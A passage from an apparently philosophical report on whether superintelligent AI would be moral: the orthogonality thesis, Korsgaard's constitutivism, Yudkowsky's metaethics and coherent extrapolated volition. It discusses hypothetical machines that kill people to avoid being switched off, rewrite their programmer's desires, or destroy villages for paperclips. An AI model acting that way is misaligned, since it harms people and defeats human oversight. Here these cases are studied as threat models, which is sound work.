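Many realists would accept the first premise. The second is plausible if "fully rational" has its thick sense, but the example of the Tuesday man supports only part of it. He neglects his own pain, so curing him would make him prudent, and a prudent machine might care only about its own happiness. The post's answer is another of Parfit's arguments, that the line between oneself and others is arbitrary. That is much more controversial than the claim about Tuesdays. Sidgwick, for example, thought it contrary to common sense to deny that the distinction between one person and another is "real and fundamental".

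The third premise is the hardest to defend. The post compares the paperclip maximiser with an imaginary being that reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution, which it rejects. We can imagine such a being, but we would expect a real superintelligence to work out that evolution is true. However, rejecting evolution, like bad arithmetic, leads to bad predictions, for instance about how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, whereas preferring paperclips to happiness need not make an agent's predictions any worse.

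The post also points out that natural selection shaped people to breed, yet they can see that Parfit's imagined man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, is irrational. But Parfit's readers already care about their future pain, and only have to notice that Tuesdays are no exception. A paperclip maximiser may have no such concern to extend. Parfit also stipulated that the man has no false beliefs, so a cleverer version of him would have no error to discover. If he is irrational, someone can know all the relevant facts and still be irrational in this way.

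Experience with people offers some support for the third premise. Dung cites Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This may show that intelligence and decency tend to go together in humans, but most humans have some sympathy for others to begin with, so it is much weaker evidence about a machine that starts with none.

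### Petersen on goals that a machine has to learn

Petersen tries to show how a machine might reach ethical goals even if it started with a goal like making paperclips. He begins with how hard it is to define a paperclip. Programmers would have to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that snap when used, and whether something is still a paperclip once the machine has turned all the paper into paperclips. They could answer some of these questions in advance, but the machine would keep meeting new ones, so Petersen concludes that it would have to learn the details of its own final goal.

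Petersen considers an argument, which he traces to Hume, that nothing can learn a final goal. If a machine has a reason to revise its goal, it must be judging that goal by some further standard, and meeting that standard was its real goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has not learned anything. Petersen replies that people often make a vague goal more precise. Someone who wants to be happy may spend years working out what that involves. He thinks people do this by seeking coherence, adjusting their goals and beliefs until these fit together as well as possible. Coherence is too formal to be a goal itself, but it can rule some goals out. For example, a machine could not coherently aim both to make clips shorter than 20 nanometres and to avoid making them.

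One design that Bostrom has considered works in a similar way. The machine has a list of possible scores, U1, U2 and so on, and gives each a probability of being the correct one. In a simplified version, it rates a state s by the average

P(U1 is correct) × U1(s) + P(U2 is correct) × U2(s) + …

Suppose U1 counts only clips that can hold paper, U2 counts anything shaped like a clip, and the machine gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A plan that makes 1,000 microscopic clips scores 0.3 × 1,000 = 300. A plan that makes 400 usable clips scores 400, because they count under both, so the machine chooses it. If the probabilities were reversed, the microscopic clips would score 700 and the machine would choose them instead.

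Petersen then argues that working out its own goal would lead the machine to consider other people's goals. A program can copy itself, so there may be no fact about which later program is the same machine. The machine cares instead that its successors continue to pursue its goal. Petersen thinks it would also see itself as a successor of its designers, so it would ask why they wanted paperclips and aim to make useful ones. Even if its designer were a mad scientist seeking revenge on a former boss, her goals would be connected with other people's, and the machine would find no clear place to stop tracing those connections. It would end up seeking the most coherent way to combine everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

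Caring what its successors want probably doesn't commit a machine to caring what its designers intended. It has a practical reason to care what its successors want, because they will decide how many paperclips to make, but its designers' intentions don't matter to it in the same way once it is running. People know that natural selection shaped them to reproduce, but those who use contraception don't usually think they have misunderstood their own goals. A machine could also make its goal precise by choosing whichever definition of "paperclip" is easiest to satisfy, which would be coherent but terrible for everyone else.

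The argument works better if engineers design the machine to treat its goal as something to discover. But what it discovers depends on where they tell it to look. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) discusses Bostrom's example of a machine that must realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The machine may get better at guessing those values, but it still pursues whatever the envelope describes, so if the envelope contains a paperclip design, better learning will lead to more paperclips.

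In 2016 Petersen conceded that programmers might be able to specify a paperclip precisely, by its alloy, shape and size, leaving the machine nothing to learn about its goal. If that were enough for a superintelligence, he wrote, we would still be in serious trouble. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. By 2020 he called the comfort this offered "pretty cold".

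Petersen's later proposal relies more on designers. They would reward a machine for many simple signs of human happiness, such as laughter, contented sighs and a lack of coercion, hoping it would look for whatever underlies them all. The designers would have to get this mixture right, and Petersen warns that they might get only one attempt.

### Agents and shmagents

Korsgaard, who follows Kant, makes a more ambitious claim about coherence. She thinks certain principles are part of what it is to be an agent. One is that we should take the means to our ends. Another is Kant's categorical imperative, the requirement to act only on principles we could will everyone to follow. She holds that people make themselves into agents by following these principles. Anyone who acts at all would then already be committed to morality. As Petersen points out, if Korsgaard is right, and if a system has to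 be a coherent agent to be intelligent, every superintelligence will be ethical.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Korsgaard that a Caligula who wanted to cause as much suffering as possible could be thoroughly coherent. A paperclip maximiser seems no less coherent.

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, raises a different objection. He asks why anyone should care about being an agent, even if agency has norms built into it. A being could instead be a "shmagent", which lacks whatever is essential to agency but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. By comparison, moving bishops diagonally is part of playing chess, but this gives someone a reason to do so only if they have a reason to play chess. In *Shmagency Revisited*, Enoch argues that the norms of agency could be as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have, unless we have some independent reason to be agents.

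Some of Korsgaard's defenders answer that nobody can opt out of agency as they can opt out of a chess game. Someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, which is something agents do. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents real reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Either answer might satisfy a person who wonders why they should be moral, but neither would affect a shmagent that designs factories without ever asking what reason it has to do so.

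Even if Korsgaard is right, a paperclip maximiser could be an agent that acts badly, provided that agents can break the norms they are committed to, as people seem to whenever they act badly. If a system has to follow the norms to be an agent at all, then the maximiser is not one. But refusing to call it an agent, like refusing to call it intelligent, would not change its behaviour or its power. Petersen similarly writes that a system that behaves as though it values paperclips above everything else is "no less dangerous" if philosophers decide that it has no genuine values.

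The machine would be impossible only if planning well in a wide range of situations required following Korsgaard's norms. That is a claim about how planning works, and analyzing the word "agent" can't establish it.

Whether the machine counts as an agent could still matter morally. If it is not an agent, perhaps it can't do wrong, any more than an earthquake can. The deaths it caused would be just as terrible, but only the people who built it could be to blame.

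### Müller and Cannon on two notions of intelligence

The word "intelligent" can also have a thin or a thick sense, and Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI risk confuses the two. As they present it, the case has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Müller and Cannon think the first premise is true only of general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, and the second only of instrumental intelligence. If so, the conclusion does not follow.

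To support this, Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for playing Go. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But they don't seem to expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can look beyond the board and think about bribery would stop before considering whether its goal is worth having.

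A Go program could look beyond the board without questioning its goal. An ordinary Go program compares moves by the board positions they lead to. Engineers could let it consider other actions, such as bribery, and predict other events, such as someone reaching for the off switch. This would expand the choice rule's lists of actions and states, but U would still be based on wins. Müller and Cannon's own example of general intelligence is similar. They contrast a foot soldier, who carries out orders, with a general, who keeps rethinking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general considers far more than the soldier does, but her goal is still to win the war.

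The argument for AI risk can therefore use instrumental intelligence in both premises, as long as that intelligence extends to almost any situation. People would struggle to control a machine that had far more of it than they did, and the machine could use it for many different goals. The mathematician Olle Häggström also defends a single, instrumental notion of intelligence in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), his reply to the paper.

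Müller and Cannon are right that a machine better than people at almost everything would also be better at ethical reasoning. They add that people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones, so we should expect a superintelligence to be able to do the same. Häggström agrees that it could reflect on its final goal, though he thinks it is unclear how often it would. But to decide whether to change its goal, it needs some way of comparing the old one with the new. If a paperclip maximiser considers protecting ecosystems instead, and compares the two goals by the standard it already has, it will switch only if

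(expected paperclips if it switches) > (expected paperclips if it does not).

A paperclip maximiser would rarely serve its goal by changing it, but Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful machine threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the other machine will create and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser would then rewrite its own goal for the sake of paperclips, so a machine can adopt a better goal without any moral insight.

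The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent maximiser could not see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did this never had the goal of maximising paperclips, and that its real goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. He admits this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of making paperclips. He also accepts that the maximiser would probably give up its goal if moral realism and the premises about knowledge and motivation are all true, but he is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

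Even if Müller and Cannon are right about the word "intelligence", this does little to weaken the decoupling claim. They accept that the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, and that very capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Judging a machine and predicting what it will do

We can use a thick notion of rationality to conclude that a paperclip maximiser is making a mistake and ought to stop, and that a fully rational mind in its place would stop. Even if all of this is true, the machine might never stop. Similarly, if a faulty calculator shows 5 whenever someone enters 2 + 2, we can use arithmetic to show that the answer is wrong, but we need to know about the fault to predict that the calculator will show 5 again.

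We can use arithmetic to predict what a working calculator will show, because engineers designed it to give correct answers and checked that it did. Thick rationality could similarly help us predict what a machine will do, if its design or training had made it respond to what is worth pursuing. Telling a friend that a plan is pointless often works because most people already care whether their plans have a point.

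## Yudkowsky's account of morality as a fixed computation

By 2008 Yudkowsky had long since given up the view that a superintelligence would discover what is right and do it. He now thought that moral arguments need not have any effect on a paperclip maximiser. But he also thought that turning the universe into paperclips would be wrong even if every human came to approve of it. He published a theory that year to reconcile these views. In this theory, "right" names one particular way of scoring outcomes. Each outcome's score is as definite as the sum of 2 and 3, but a machine that ranks outcomes in some other way need never calculate it.

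### The pebble-sorters

In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a species that cares more than anything about arranging pebbles into heaps of the correct size. Its members know that seven pebbles make a correct heap and eight do not, but they can't say why. The reader soon notices that the correct sizes are prime numbers. The pebble-sorters argue about large heaps, and some of them get the answer wrong. For example, anyone who approves of a heap of 91 is mistaken, and others can show this by dividing it into seven heaps of 13.

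Some pebble-sorters expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to build correct heaps. Humans are a counterexample, since we can tell which numbers are prime but have no urge to make heaps of those sizes. Yudkowsky uses "p-right" for what the pebble-sorters pursue. He thinks both species could agree that splitting a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19 is p-right and that there is no moral reason to do it, though they would still spend their time very differently.

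The pebble-sorters are trying to answer a definite question that they can't state, and they can get better at answering it without ever learning to state it. Yudkowsky thinks we are in a similar position with morality.

### A rule that nobody can write down

The earlier formula M(s) = f(B(s)) did not specify f, the rule that turns a complete non-moral description of a state into its moral value. For Yudkowsky, f is roughly the rule our own moral reasoning would settle on if we could extend it far enough. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes this extension as knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and understanding and controlling ourselves better. Someone who wants revenge on another family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might reconsider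 after seeing how much bitterness they feel towards people who wear them.

The rule starts from things people value, such as life, happiness, knowledge and love. It also includes the arguments that could change this list and the standards people use to tell a good argument from a trick. Nobody could write all this down, but we know enough about it to exclude some candidates, just as someone who often miscounts can still be sure that the number of apples on a table is not a paperclip.

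Arbital compares a moral fact to the number of apples on a table. That number doesn't depend on what anyone believes, and neither does the fact that 17 is prime.

Yudkowsky returned to the theory in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), which begins with three people who find an unclaimed pie at the same moment. One of them, Zaire, wants all of it. Yudkowsky says that a third each is fair, whatever Zaire thinks. Fairness can't be whatever everyone thinks is fair, because then their opinions wouldn't be about anything in particular.

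He also argues that what is right can't depend on a physical object. If the rules of morality were written on a stone tablet, somebody could carve in a new rule saying that it is good to slaughter babies, but hardly anyone believes that this could make it good. Yudkowsky concludes that moral truths are logical truths, not physical ones.

A utilitarian and a Kantian could both accept this argument, so it doesn't establish which rule f is. Yudkowsky looks for f in human minds because the word "right" has to get its meaning from somewhere. If nothing in our thinking determined what we mean by it, we could hardly be so sure that it doesn't mean "leads to the most paperclips".

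### Ord's summary and the two calculators

The philosopher Toby Ord summarized the theory as the claim that "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), using the example of an AI that follows the principle "Do what I want."

The AI scores a future by how much it contains of what its programmer wants, and gives strong desires more weight. If the programmer weakly wants X and there are 20 units of it, the score is 20. If the programmer strongly wants Y and there are 30 units of it, the score is 60. Suppose X is hard to make and Y is iron atoms. The AI gets the highest score by changing the programmer into someone who strongly wants iron atoms, and then making lots of them. Yudkowsky argues that forbidding the AI to change the programmer wouldn't help, because even talking to people changes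 them.

He compares this AI to an odd calculator. When someone presses 2, + and 3, an ordinary calculator computes the sum of 2 and 3, but the odd one computes the answer to "What will this calculator display?" It could display 5 or 9 and be correct either way, because displaying a number makes it the answer. If "right" meant whatever I decide to do, I would be like the odd calculator and could never decide wrongly. Ord's condition of full information rules out decisions based on ignorance, but his summary still implies that if something turned me into a person who would choose murder even when fully informed, I should commit murder.

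According to Yudkowsky, people who wonder what they should do are asking how to keep their friends from harm, how everyone could have more fun, and a thousand other things. An act is right if it answers this long question. The question is not about what the person asking it will turn out to want.

Ord was not satisfied and asked where each person's question comes from. He asked whether someone whose preferences later change has started to mean something else by "should", or was mistaken either before or after the change. The answer on Arbital is that the meaning of "right" is fixed for each person at a single moment and is determined by extending that person's reasoning from that moment.

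Yudkowsky's account is closer to Ord's summary than his reply to Ord suggests. The two give roughly the same answer about what I should do as things actually are, but they differ about situations in which I have become someone with different values.

### If a pill made us love murder

Arbital describes a pill that makes people think secretly murdering children is right. It would be absurd to reason that the pill will make you kill children, but that taking it is fine because killing them will then be all right.

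On Yudkowsky's theory, taking the pill would not make murder right. Let E(b) be the rule we would get by extending the reasoning of someone with mind b. Let b₀ be your actual mind and b₁ the mind you would have after taking the pill. Suppose E(b₀) gives a murder a value of −100 and E(b₁) gives it +50. On Ord's summary, the value depends on the mind you have at the time, so a murder would be worth +50 after you took the pill. On Yudkowsky's theory, the word "right" as you use it now refers to E(b₀), so a murder is worth −100 whether or not you take the pill. After taking it, you might call murder "right", but you would be referring to E(b₁).

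Philosophers call an expression rigid if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation. "Eight" is rigid, but "the number of planets in the solar system" is not, because it would have picked out 9 if there had been one more planet. On this account, "right" is rigid in the same way as "eight" and refers to a fixed rule. We find the rule by examining our own minds, as we might arrive at the number 8 by counting planets, but the rule would be the same even if our minds were different.

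Yudkowsky accepts this result but dislikes the label. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, he writes that he cares about fairness itself, not the word "fair". Someone who uses the same sound to mean something else hasn't said anything false.

### Why a paperclip maximiser is not disagreeing

In the earlier example, a machine can make ten extra paperclips by destroying a village. The rule f gives the destruction a value of −1000, while U, the machine's own score, gives the plan 100. These values are answers to different questions, so they don't contradict each other, just as "7 is prime" doesn't contradict "7 is less than 10". We and the machine can agree both that f gives −1000 and that the plan makes 100 paperclips.

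The 2012 post uses the made-up word "clippyflurph" for what the machine has in place of a justification. A human can correctly call making paperclips arbitrary, because nothing justifies it by the standards that give "arbitrary" its meaning. When the machine finds no clippyflurph for preserving life, it isn't calling that arbitrary in return, because clippyflurph has nothing to do with justification.

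According to the same post, logical facts affect the universe only where some part of it computes them, and a paperclip maximiser need not compute f, just as a pocket calculator doesn't.

On this account, moral truths are therefore not universally compelling, as Arbital accepts. No moral argument moves the maximiser, but concluding from this that no moral argument is sound wouldn't move it either.

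### Whether this is subjectivism with a fixed reference

Ord told Yudkowsky that people commonly call his position moral relativism or, more technically, anti-realism. Another commenter explained the complaint by saying that whether an act is good by a particular person's standards may be objective, but on this theory nothing makes one person's standards more correct than another's, except those standards themselves.

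The metre was once defined as the length of a metal bar kept near Paris. If the bar's makers had made it shorter, people would have used the word "metre" for a different length, but the length we now call a metre would have been the same. Nobody thinks this shows that there is anything special about that length. A critic can similarly argue that rigid reference explains why murder would still be wrong if we all came to love it, but that the rule that makes it wrong is only the one we happened to start with.

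Yudkowsky replies by asking what "special" would mean here. Suppose someone worries that it isn't *really* better to save lives than to make paperclips. The word "really" must add something, and once we say what it adds, we will have another ranking of outcomes. If the worried person cares about that ranking, it will probably put lives above paperclips too. Yudkowsky doesn't think we can compare standards without using some standard to do it.

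Many realists will answer that they never wanted to step outside every standard. They think one standard has authority over everyone, including those who reject it, and would have had that authority even if humans had evolved to sort pebbles. Yudkowsky's theory includes no such standard, which is probably why Carlsmith says Yudkowsky's outlook rests on anti-realism.

Arbital counts the theory as realist because, on this theory, there is a fact about how right something is and people can be wrong about it. That classification is defensible under the definition of realism used in this report, since the theory implies that a change in our attitudes would not change which acts are wrong. But the theory is closely related to constructivism, and philosophers disagree about whether constructivism counts as realism. Asking whether torture would still be wrong if everyone approved of it can't settle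 the matter, because both this theory and Parfit's imply that it would be.

### What the pebble-sorters could say about us

Everything Yudkowsky says about humans and pebble-sorters stays true if the two change places. We can truly say that a galaxy containing only prime heaps would be pointless, and pebble-sorters can just as truly say that a galaxy full of music and laughter would be p-pointless. A paperclip maximiser that used language could likewise explain that its word "clippy" refers rigidly, and that using metal for hospitals instead of paperclips would be unclippy even if a pill made it love hospitals.

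Yudkowsky accepts all this but denies that it makes him a relativist. On his account, humans are better than pebble-sorters, and although pebble-sorters are p-better than humans, that is not a claim about what is better.

The reply is consistent, but it implies that if humans and pebble-sorters wanted the same planet, both sides could know every fact, including every moral and p-moral one, and be no closer to agreement. A realist like Parfit expects there to be a further truth about who has more reason to give way, and thinks the side that missed it would be making a mistake.

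Carlsmith finds a related difficulty in *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis's defence of objective values. Lewis contrasts old birds teaching young ones to fly with a poultry-keeper who shapes birds for purposes they know nothing about. He thinks people who stop believing in objective values can only treat the next generation as the poultry-keeper does. Carlsmith takes the worry seriously. On Yudkowsky's view, we could help a paperclip maximiser to see which plan makes the most paperclips. But if we want it to value happiness instead, it seems we could only alter its mind to be more like ours, not show it a truth it had missed.

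Carlsmith doesn't accept that this always amounts to tyranny. Suppose you can create either Alice, who would love only paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy. Creating Bob is very different from breaking into Alice's house at night and rewriting her brain. Bob is glad to exist, and his choices are as free as anyone's, even if you knew what they would be. Carlsmith also points out that an unpleasant consequence of anti-realism is not evidence for realism. But he is less confident than many of Yudkowsky's readers that realism is false, and he wants people to be able to notice if it is true.

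### Whether humans share one rule

Most people who call morality transpersonal mean that the same moral truths apply to everyone. On Yudkowsky's theory, this depends on whether E(b) is the same for different people. Suppose a machine could give someone blissful experiences for life while cutting them off from reality. Maria's rule gives this +10 and Tom's gives it −5. When Maria calls it good and Tom calls it bad, both are right, and they aren't disagreeing, just as a human and a paperclip maximiser aren't.

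It is still true for everyone that Maria's rule gives +10, but that doesn't make her rule a shared morality. It is also true for everyone that a certain factory makes the most paperclips, and nobody would call paperclip-making a shared morality for that reason.

In another essay, Carlsmith argues that such differences may be large. Yudkowsky has written that a future in which people repeated one perfect experience for ever, or lived without contact with reality, would lose nearly all its value. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with either. If they still felt this way after as much reflection as they liked, they would be something like paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view. People with similar values can also want very different things when they take those values to extremes. Classical utilitarians agree about most everyday cases with people who care only about preventing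 suffering, but classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the other group would be content to leave it empty.

Carlsmith calls the idea that reflection would lead people to agree on values a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He adds that Yudkowsky's reasons for distrusting machines count against it. Yudkowsky argues that a machine that reflects on its goals could end up with almost any, because failed predictions expose false beliefs but not bad goals. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument doesn't apply to humans.

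Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that most moral disagreement between humans may come from missing facts, unfamiliar arguments or damage that people would want to repair. He suggested that even a psychopath shares our morality if the psychopath would choose to take a cure after understanding what it did. But Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* concedes that people probably don't all have the same moral question in their heads.

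The theory can hold even if people disagree about some things. Carlsmith himself expects that many humans, given enormous power, would create something far better than paperclips. If nearly everyone's rule gives a terrible score to killing everyone for paperclips, then it is true for nearly everyone that doing so is wrong, whatever they think about machines that provide bliss. This is weaker than a universal truth, because it could fail for someone whose values were strange enough.

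There may not even be a single rule for one person. *On the limits of idealized values* criticises views on which what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value, arguing that they are circular, indeterminate and too passive. If the idealised version considers only good arguments, we already need to know which arguments are good. If hearing the same arguments in a different order would lead you to different conclusions, there may be no fact about what you would finally conclude. And people partly decide who to become, so they can't always work out what to value by asking what a future self would value. If E(b) has several equally good values, some moral questions will have no definite answer, though murder could still be wrong under every one of those values.

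### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky had already proposed a machine to match this theory in his 2004 essay on coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. The machine would model people's minds in enough detail to predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's volition from their decision. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is for A but his volition is for B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. Similarly, if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, his volition does not include killing Steve.

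The machine would then look for agreement among these predicted wishes, weighing how strong and clear each preference is as well as how many people share it. A weak and confused preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The machine would also need less agreement to prevent something than to steer everyone towards one narrow future. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want not to become paperclips, but people might never agree about pizza toppings. The machine would stop the paperclip maximiser and let people choose their own pizza. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should shut down safely.

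Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a first step. The machine would work out what people would want in its place and could then rewrite or remove itself.

Yudkowsky planned for the possibility that he was wrong about moral theory. If a moral argument were so compelling that any open-minded human who heard it would have to accept it, the people CEV predicts would accept it too, since they have had time to consider far more arguments. Their wishes would change to fit, and the machine would act on the argument although its programmers had never heard of it. This works whether the argument is compelling because it reveals an objective truth or because of something peculiar to human brains. But CEV would miss any moral truth that no human would ever accept, however long they reflected.

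Yudkowsky says that CEV has no moral authority. He describes it as something humans would build, which would reflect humanity "in an odd but useful way". If it did something he disagreed with, he might suspect that he had overlooked a reason, but he would not be obliged to change his mind. This fits the theory he published later. According to Arbital, if a trustworthy AI tells you that you would not want to eat cows after thinking about it for long enough, you have learned something about whether eating cows is right. But the AI's report does not make eating cows wrong, just as a calculator does not make the answer to a sum correct. CEV also combines the wishes of many people, who may not share your moral rule.

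Yudkowsky also feared that people would be harmed by relying on the machine for their moral opinions. They might one day ask what they would want on reflection and learn only that they would ask the machine, which would make them like the calculator that computes its own output.

In a comment on the 2008 post, Tom McCabe raised a case in which CEV and morality could diverge. Suppose someone reprogrammed everybody to like murder. Under Yudkowsky's theory, murder would still be wrong, as we now use the word. But a machine following CEV might act differently depending on when it examined people's minds, because after the change it might find that they wanted more murders, even on reflection.

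A selfish majority would cause the same problem without any reprogramming. Yudkowsky thought it a real possibility that 80% of people, even after reflection, would allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them. He refused to forbid this in advance because he thought that if he wrote a list of ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Instead, he suggested that someone might review the outcome beforehand, with the power only to approve or stop it. Arbital later proposed that the predicted wishes of the project's contributors could provide this check. If the machine predicted that they would reject the result, it would try again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given the power.

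How the machine combines people's wishes matters too. One method, which Arbital traces to Bostrom, has them bargain, with each person getting an equal chance of becoming dictator if they fail to agree. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the danger. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Everyone else then expects the lottery to be worth

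0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

They would rather have nothing at all, so the 1% could demand almost everything in exchange for not creating hell.

### Bostrom's alternative

Bostrom considers a more direct approach in *Superintelligence* (2014). Designers would give a machine the goal of doing what is morally right and rely on its intelligence to find out what that is. This resembles Yudkowsky's 1998 plan, except that Bostrom doesn't expect the machine to pursue what is right unless its designers give it that goal. If Bostrom's approach worked, nobody would have to decide whose wishes to include or how to combine them, and a selfish majority could not choose torture.

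The proposal depends much more on moral realism than CEV does. If there are no moral truths of the required kind, the machine has nothing to aim at, so Bostrom suggests that it could follow CEV or shut down. The moral truth might also be very bad for us. Suppose the right act is always the one that produces the most pleasure, and that a universe of matter arranged for pure pleasure would contain ten times as much of it as a flourishing civilisation. A machine that did what was right would take us apart to build that universe. Bostrom therefore also discusses a machine that does what humanity's CEV prefers among the morally permissible acts. This would save us unless morality requires producing as much good as possible.

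Arbital objects that designers can't just tell a machine to compute what is "right", because they have to give it a question it can compute, not only a word. On Yudkowsky's theory, that question is in human minds, so a machine with Bostrom's goal would have to study them and might end up doing much the same as CEV. For a realist who thinks that people could reflect for ever and still be wrong, the two machines could behave very differently. Bostrom's might act on a truth that no human would ever accept, if it could discover it, while CEV never would, even if that meant giving people something terrible that they would all still want.

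## From possible systems to likely ones

A machine that ignores moral truth could be possible even if engineers are unlikely to build one. The argument by construction uses a machine that ranks outcomes by counting paperclips to show that at least one such design exists. How much people should worry depends on which designs engineers' methods will produce, and we can't learn that from the choice rule.

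### Caplan's complaint

In 2016 Yudkowsky listed four statements and asked which of them the economist Bryan Caplan denied. The first was the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky summarised partly as the claim that AIs are not automatically nice. He then wrote that a paperclip maximiser would harm people because it could use their atoms, not because it hated them, and that AIs might become far more capable very quickly. Yudkowsky concluded that unfriendly AI is a critical problem.

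Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but called this "a flimsy reason to worry", since no species is automatically nice, including ours. He thought Yudkowsky's conclusion needed the stronger premise that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found this plausible too, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose. That prospect scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist.

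He made a similar complaint about the claim that rapid gains in capability are a "possibility". That is literally true in every scenario, so he wanted a probability and a time frame. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that "only probabilities matter", though he would not name a year. His reply was about speed, but the same standard applies to the orthogonality thesis.

A reader called John thought Caplan had conceded too much, because if a paperclip maximiser would take us apart for our atoms, dangerous machines seem easy to make by accident. But we can't infer from what a paperclip maximiser would do how often engineers who wanted something else would end up with one. Another reader, roystgnr, gave a better reason to expect accidents. Every large program has bugs, and he had fixed some that corrupted whole hard drives. He always started by restoring a backup, which we couldn't do for the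 world.

A third reader, who signed as mjgeddes, gave each of Yudkowsky's four statements a 50% chance and multiplied them to get about 6%. He concluded that there was probably nothing to worry about. The correct calculation is

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3).

If each of the last three statements has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the combined probability is about 26%. Even a 6% chance of a machine destroying the world would be high.

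### Which claims the construction does not reach

The forum post that criticised Armstrong for concentrating on convergence also distinguishes three claims that people defend under the name "orthogonality thesis". The weakest is that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. A stronger one is that there is a substantial chance that such machines will have harmful goals. The strongest is that intelligence and goals are almost entirely independent, so we can't predict a machine's goals from its intelligence. The name makes these claims easy to confuse, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

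Let p(g) be the probability that engineers' methods give a machine goal g. The probability that they produce a disastrous machine is then

the sum of p(g) over all disastrous goals g.

The construction shows that a machine could have some of these goals, but it gives no information about p. Suppose a machine could have any of 1,000 goals, and 999 of them are disastrous. If engineers picked one at random, disaster would be 99.9% likely. If their methods gave the machine the one good goal nine times out of ten, disaster would be 10% likely.

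The construction also doesn't show that all goals are equally easy to give a machine, or that a machine would keep a worthless goal while it learned. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with human-like values. If he is right, simple goals are more likely than human-like ones, which is not reassuring. But hardly any AI developers want to destroy the world, and that makes dangerous goals less likely.

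### Goertzel on random minds and stupid goals

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected to arguments that count possible minds. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) is a written debate between Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, who at the time directed the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research group. They discuss what Goertzel called the "Scary Idea", that a superhuman AI built without a careful theory of friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. Goertzel recalled asking people connected with the institute for an argument for this idea and hearing that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost never be friendly to humans.

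Goertzel answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AI a roughly human-like design and friendly-looking goals, and raise it with care. This is a good reply to the counting argument because it challenges the assumption about p. But good intentions make a good goal more likely only to the extent that the engineers' methods carry them out. Muehlhauser conceded that the institute had never published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea that satisfied him.

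Goertzel also doubted that a superintelligence could devote itself to a worthless goal, such as reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. When he called this goal stupid, Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standards of Goertzel's own goals. Goertzel then suggested that "stupid" could mean that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with this goal if it interacted freely with the world and could revise its goals in light of experience.

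That is a claim about probability, and it could be true even if a Mickey Mouse machine is possible. But Goertzel suspected such a machine is impossible. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so he thought any real intelligence might rely partly on processes that its explicit goals don't control. Its goals might then drift, and he expected them to drift away from stupid ones. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this, and complained that the institute had none for the opposite view.

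Computation uses resources, which is a reason to expect drift in general, but this doesn't explain why a machine would drift away from Mickey Mouse and not away from protecting people. Goertzel's intuition about the direction of drift has to come from something else, perhaps what he expected a system to learn from experience.

### Bad advice that spreads

Language models offer some evidence about how learned values change. Developers train such a model to predict text, most of which people wrote, and then to behave as a helpful assistant, without writing down a U for it. Researchers can then fine-tune the model, giving it a small amount of extra training, and see what else changes.

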